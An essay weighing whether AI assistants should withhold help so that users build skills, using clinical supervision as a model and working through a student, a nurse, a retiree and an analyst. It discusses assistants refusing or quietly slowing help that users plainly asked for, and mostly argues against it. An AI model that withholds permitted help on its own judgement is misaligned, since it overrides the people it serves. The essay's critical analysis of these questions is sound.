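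Nobody can yet measure how much one person learns from one query. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* found no study of general-purpose assistants that connects, at any meaningful scale, records of a person's use with what they later remember and can do unaided. A randomised trial of new analysts could estimate the average gain, but that average might be wrong for a particular analyst, and the trial wouldn't establish how much the skill is worth to her or who may decide that.

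The gain probably isn't constant either. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model people whose skill grows with practice and decays when they delegate, and who delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. They eventually become either highly skilled and rarely delegate, or unskilled and delegate everything. With the model's standard settings, someone exactly as skilled as the AI moves towards the unskilled outcome if they delegate more than a third of their work. The model is uncalibrated, so that figure shouldn't be used as a guide to how much to delegate. But if the pattern is right, a little practice could be worth far more to an analyst near the tipping point than to one far from it, and an assistant that valued every query at one unit would coach both the same way.

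## The argument for transfer, premise by premise

Given enough numbers, a developer can work out when an assistant should step back, but that doesn't establish that assistants ought to withdraw help in the first place. The case for copying clinical supervisors rests on five premises:

1. The person has reason to be able to do the task alone.
2. The assistant can judge when the person is ready.
3. Stepping back builds the person's ability.
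4. The people who bear the cost of the person's mistakes accept it.
5. The assistant has standing to withhold help, meaning that it is entitled to do so.

If all five premises are true, the assistant should withdraw help in steps, as an attending does. How firmly it should do so is a separate question. It may offer to step back and let the person decline, which does little harm if a premise is false. It may step back by default and give full help when asked. A default affects everyone who doesn't bother to change it, so the premises should be true of most people it covers. Or it may refuse help that the person has plainly asked for. This overrides a particular person, so the premises have to be true of that person.

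Most of the premises hold in residency because of how hospitals arrange training, although the evidence for the third is thin even there. Someone who uses an AI assistant at work has few of these arrangements.

### Whether anyone needs the skill

If the assistant will always be there, the person may never have to manage without it. The blogger carlolc presents this as a dilemma in *No, AI won't deskill students*. If AI does a task badly, students who rely on it get poor marks, which gives them a reason to learn. If AI does the task well, they no longer need the skill, just as few people now need to do long division on paper. carlolc admits that a student may need a skill and still pass every course without finding out that he lacks it, but argues that the fault lies with lax marking, which let students pass without understanding long before AI.

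In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher Danaher made a related point about tasks in people's private lives. If someone values a skill only for its results, losing it matters only to the extent that they are likely to lose the tool too and would suffer without it. Danaher's bank, for example, tracks his spending. He has probably become worse at tracking it himself, but he saves more money and always found the task boring. He adds that people who are short of money or time have less attention to spare, so help with routine tasks may leave them better able to deal with their other problems. Practising those tasks uses up some of that attention.

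These arguments are hard to answer for many tasks. They are weaker for a tool that is nearly always right but occasionally fails, because such a tool is neither good nor bad in the way the dilemma requires. *Managing the Human Fallback* gives the example of Google, where AI generates about three quarters of new code and engineers approve it. When the code is wrong or the AI is unavailable, an engineer has to do the work.

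The paper's economic model separates how good the AI's output is when it works from how often it works. A worker's skill erodes while the AI does her job. It grows when she stays involved and sometimes has to cope with a failure. To keep her skill from falling, she must stay involved in at least this share of the work:

share = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill erodes, and φ is how fast she learns. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. So as AI becomes more reliable, people need the skill less often and find it harder to keep.

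Nobody has estimated these values from real workers. The result also depends on assuming that people learn nothing when they work with an AI that never fails. Students have learned from correct worked examples and from AI tutors, so the model probably exaggerates the difficulty when the AI explains its work.

carlolc accepts part of this reply and makes two exceptions. Some habits form most easily early in life, before a student has a machine to lean on. And in some jobs, such as surgery and flying, the need for a skill can arrive faster than anyone could learn it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, point out that people usually relearn a lost skill much faster than they first learned it. That makes deskilling less worrying wherever there is time to relearn. It is no comfort in a case of never-skilling, since the person has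 nothing to relearn.

People who no longer do the work may still have to judge it. carlolc thinks they can, because a good editor may be unable to write a novel, and students can learn to judge AI's work if someone makes them do it and corrects them. That seems right, but it depends on someone doing the correcting, and an analyst who approves a plausible wrong total usually is not corrected. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who feel dependent on AI, one participant reported that their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. This is one person's impression, and it concerns writing code, so it does not show whether their judgement of code had suffered.

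Similar worries go back to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues give three reasons to think AI is different. It can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic. Companies design it to keep people using it. And unlike a book, it adapts to its user. The loss of judgement matters most, because a person without it can't tell when the tool is wrong. But adapting to its user might equally make an assistant a better teacher.

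Some abilities may be worth having whatever tools exist. Danaher, for example, wants to go on reading philosophy himself. PhilTech Talks' *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem* extends this to broad human capacities, including social and creative ones, and argues that people who lose them live worse lives. Few people would value joining database tables in this way. For most work tasks, whether someone needs unaided skill depends on how likely the tool is to fail and how much warning they would get.

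### Judging readiness without a certificate

Even attendings need many ratings from several colleagues to judge a resident dependably. An assistant has only typed text and often can't tell who wrote it, so it will sometimes step back from people who aren't ready. This mistake is easy to correct, because if the analyst can't write the join, she can say so and have help within seconds. An assistant with a rough idea of her ability can therefore reasonably make an offer or set a default, but a rough idea is a poor basis for refusing to help her.

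In medicine, these judgements also lead to board certification, which hospitals and patients can rely on without having seen the doctor operate. An assistant's judgement leads to no such credential. If the assistant concludes that the analyst can write joins alone, finance doesn't know, her next employer has no reason to believe it, and she gains neither the right nor the duty to work unchecked.

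Her employer could supply the missing step by setting a test on the practice database and letting analysts who pass it send out figures without review. A manager would make that decision, and might use the assistant's records as a competence committee uses ratings.

### Making work harder is not the same as teaching

The experiments on AI help give good reason to think that taking ready answers can leave people less skilled. They give much less reason to think that withdrawing help builds skill, because an assistant that holds back might only make the work slower.

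Chen and Gero (2026) tested this kind of obstacle in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They built six awkward versions of a chatbot, and 24 people used them for short writing tasks. One version showed its reply only while the user held down four keys spread across the keyboard. Another made users draft their own answer before it gave one, and a third replied only with questions. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six made the tasks longer and more laborious, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The effects on what people remembered were less consistent.

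An obstacle tended to help when the extra effort went into the writing, and to get in the way when it went into working the interface. The same obstacle could do either, depending on the person's goal. The study didn't measure whether people could write their next text alone, which is different from feeling that a text is their own.

The best reply is for the assistant to withhold only the part the person needs to practise, as Claude Code's learning setting is meant to do. The person's extra effort then goes into that skill.

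### Who answers for the mistakes

Hospitals can justify exposing patients to a resident's mistakes partly because an attending remains responsible for the care. The analyst's mistakes affect finance, but the assistant can't take responsibility for them as an attending would. If it lets her work alone and a wrong total reaches the accounts, it can't lose a licence or resign, and she will probably get the blame.

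Margondai and colleagues, however, argue that responsibility should pass to a person only after someone has shown that the person can do the work. Until then, the developer and the organisation that deployed the AI should share it. Otherwise, they warn, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone with nominal control who absorbs the blame for a system they couldn't realistically govern. If the assistant wrote all the analyst's joins for a year and then stepped back, under their rule she would not be solely responsible for her first double-counted total.

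This is close to what a competence committee does before it grants a standing permission. But Margondai and colleagues offer a theory without their own data, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to measure this capacity.

The lack of a supervisor matters less at level 3 because the assistant's checks keep the extra risk to finance small. Before the checks stop, a senior analyst should agree to end them and take on the responsibility an attending would have. If a mistake would affect only the user, the user's own agreement is enough.

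### Adults who never enrolled

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Residents agreed to some of it by joining a programme, but an adult who asks an assistant for a query has not. *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes the principle that withholding help on the assumption that someone can't handle it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". The assistant should instead point out risks the person may have missed and then respect their choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how assistants can disempower their users, warns that an AI risks disempowering people, even with good intentions, when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs. If an assistant refused to write the analyst's query for the sake of her independence, it would reduce her independence that afternoon.

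Limits on help can nevertheless serve what people themselves want. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes an experiment in which 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger, trained at home for 12 weeks. According to Poulidis, in *Research platform overview*, the software gave everyone automatic tips at critical positions, and one group could also ask it to reveal a move. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players who could ask learned less than half as much as the others. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* gives the figures as 30% for the players who could ask and 64% for the others. The players knew they relied on the AI too much, yet they used it more and more.

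So people's requests in the moment can defeat their own goals, and a warning may not help, since these players already knew. But they had joined clubs and volunteered for training, much as residents do, so the experiment supports limiting help for people who want to improve, but not for others.

Margondai and colleagues use the term "preference inversion" for cases where someone prefers to delegate a task, can no longer do it unaided, and denies or discounts the loss. If any of the three is missing, they regard delegation as ordinary efficiency. The distinction is useful for researchers, but it would be dangerous for an assistant to use it to disregard an adult's settled preference for having the work done. Someone who says the skill doesn't matter may be discounting a real loss or may be right, and an assistant can't tell which from a few messages.

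An assistant has better grounds for insisting when the user has consented in advance. *SwitchTube* (2026) discusses software that people use to limit their own screen time. The user sets a rule while calm, and the software enforces it when the user is tempted. Stricter tools generally work better, while Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss its limits easily. The analyst's saved instruction about attempting joins first could work the same way if she also told the assistant to make any cancellation take effect the next day. If it then refused to help her on a busy afternoon, it would be carrying out her own decision. She would be wise to include an exception for urgent figures.

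### The developer's interest and the user's exit

A company that sells an AI assistant might earn more when users stay dependent on it, whereas an attending earns nothing extra when a resident stays dependent. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less, so they call for information campaigns and regulation. They also ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, and found only ten that dealt with threats to thinking and mental health and none that dealt with deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that describe the problem in other words, and they give no sales figures to support their claim about incentives.

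A developer could also encourage dependence by accident. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, notes that behaviour that erodes people's autonomy tends to score well on measures of engagement or efficiency. A team that trained an assistant on such measures would reward it for never withdrawing help.

Low prices might have lasting effects too. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful peers and lose skill when they rely on AI. In the model, temporarily low prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after prices return to normal, because people have lost the skill to work without it. The model shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that any company plans it.

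Companies can have commercial reasons to withdraw help as well as to keep giving it. Under a flat subscription, a customer who asks for less costs less to serve, although one who needs nothing may cancel. Schools and employers may also pay for an assistant that teaches. In a study of a coaching tool, *HelpCoach* (2026), one participant said they would rather use it than an outside chatbot for assignments, because they would get unstuck and still learn. But what people say in a study is weak evidence of what they do under deadline pressure.

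Users can open another assistant. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive responses lead people to disengage or find a way round them. The paper discusses emotionally sensitive conversations, but the same seems likely when an assistant refuses to write a query. If the analyst gets her join from a different chatbot, she practises nothing, and the first assistant can't check the result or keep an accurate record of her progress.

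Because she is free to leave, the assistant's refusal is less oppressive but also nearly useless. Refusing works only if she wants to be held to her plan, or if someone with authority over the setting has closed off the alternatives, as an invigilator does in an examination hall. In both cases the right to withhold help comes from a person or an institution, not from the assistant.

### Four people

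How much of the argument survives depends on who is asking.

| | Student before an exam | Nurse learning doses | Retiree with one letter | Analyst paid for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has reason to act alone | Yes | Yes | No | She does, but her employer may not |
| Assistant can judge readiness | Fairly well, from practice problems | Well, if she takes unaided tests | It has no need to | Roughly |
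| Stepping back builds ability | Probably | Probably | Perhaps, but he has no use for it | Probably, while she is learning |
| Those who bear the errors accept them | Yes, in practice | In exercises only | Yes, if he is the only one affected | Only if the company agrees |
| Assistant has standing to withhold | If he or his school grants it | From her training programme | No | If she and the company grant it |
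| What the assistant may do | Step back by default | Insist, in exercises | Write the letter | Offer, or step back by default in agreed practice time |

A 17-year-old has a maths exam in three weeks and will sit it without AI, so he will certainly need to solve problems unaided by then. His practice problems have known answers, and his mistakes on them harm nobody. The assistant should coach him by default and do less as he improves.

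His good intentions may not be enough. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) found that adolescents who meant to learn did not reliably use an AI tutor in ways that matched that intention. They often asked for support but rarely checked whether the answer addressed their goal. This supports a default that he doesn't have to choose each time. In The Learning Agency's *What Educational AI Should Refuse to Do*, a teacher describes an experimental coach that goes further. It never supplies the answer and presses students to make a claim and defend it. A school could reasonably adopt such a coach, but an assistant that he opened on his own should still show him a full solution if he asks. For a topic he has never understood, a worked solution may be the best way to start.

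A nurse has to give a drug to a child who weighs 18 kg. The prescription is 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml, so the child needs 270 mg, or 11.25 ml. A misplaced decimal point would make it 112.5 ml. The nurse needs to be able to calculate the dose herself when the system is down, which is carlolc's emergency exception. She also needs enough of that skill to see at once that 112.5 ml can't be right.

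The clinical model fits her best because she is already in clinical training, with supervisors who answer for her and a programme that can test her on dozens of invented patients in an afternoon. In those exercises the assistant may insist that she work without help, since the programme has the authority to forbid it and she agreed to the rules when she enrolled. At the bedside she can still do the calculation first, but the assistant should check it every time and give the answer immediately if she asks, because a real child has not agreed to any of this.

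A retiree wants a letter to his pension provider about a missing payment, and he doesn't expect to write another. By Danaher's test, he loses nothing that matters by having the assistant write it, because he will probably have help the next time he needs a letter, and the consequences would be minor if he didn't. The assistant should write the letter. It doesn't need to offer coaching, although one short offer would do no harm.

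An AI assistant should be especially wary of deciding that the effort of doing something without help would be good for an older user at his age. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes an imaginary digital assistant that threatens to notify someone's family and doctor unless they put the wine back in the fridge and go to bed. Many people who would find that intolerable for themselves accept similar control over the life of an eighty-year-old.

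A letter of condolence to an old friend's widow would be different. Danaher mentions the view that some tasks, such as a best man's speech, call for a person's own involvement. The assistant could ask what he remembers about his friend before drafting anything. If he still wants the assistant to write the whole letter, that is his decision.

**The employee.** The junior analyst's company pays her for correct figures, and AI can produce most of them faster than she can. Her manager wants the sales report today, but she may want to be able to write queries in ten years, at another company. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes what the economists Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap, in which a worker ends up worse off over her lifetime than if AI had never arrived. This happens when whoever decides how much AI to use looks less far ahead than the worker does, or ignores what the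 skill is worth to her. The manager needn't be making a mistake, because output does rise.

She may not be free to refuse, either. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) reports that some organisations now reward employees for using AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves the work. She also won't see the harm in her results. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, a more capable AI can make an unskilled outcome more likely while delegation looks beneficial for longer.

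The company may not find it in its own interest to train her. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, a firm whose workers can't leave trains them only to the level at which they could take over when the AI fails. It gives the least skilled workers the most practice, which would favour a junior, but it reduces practice as the AI becomes more reliable. If workers can leave, firms may compete by offering jobs that build skill. They then concentrate on people who are already nearly as good as the AI, so a junior analyst may miss out. A firm can also let a rival train workers and hire them later. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firm that trains nobody earns slightly more per worker than the firm that trains (7.73 compared with 7.47).

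These are predictions from a model, and some companies do protect practice. The paper cites Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

So the analyst has good reason to want the assistant to step back, but the company pays for her time and for her mistakes. The assistant may offer her practice whenever the deadline allows. It should step back by default only during time the company has agreed to, perhaps one morning a week, and it may insist only if she and the company have both asked it to. If the company won't spare the time, the assistant shouldn't quietly slow her work down to give her practice.
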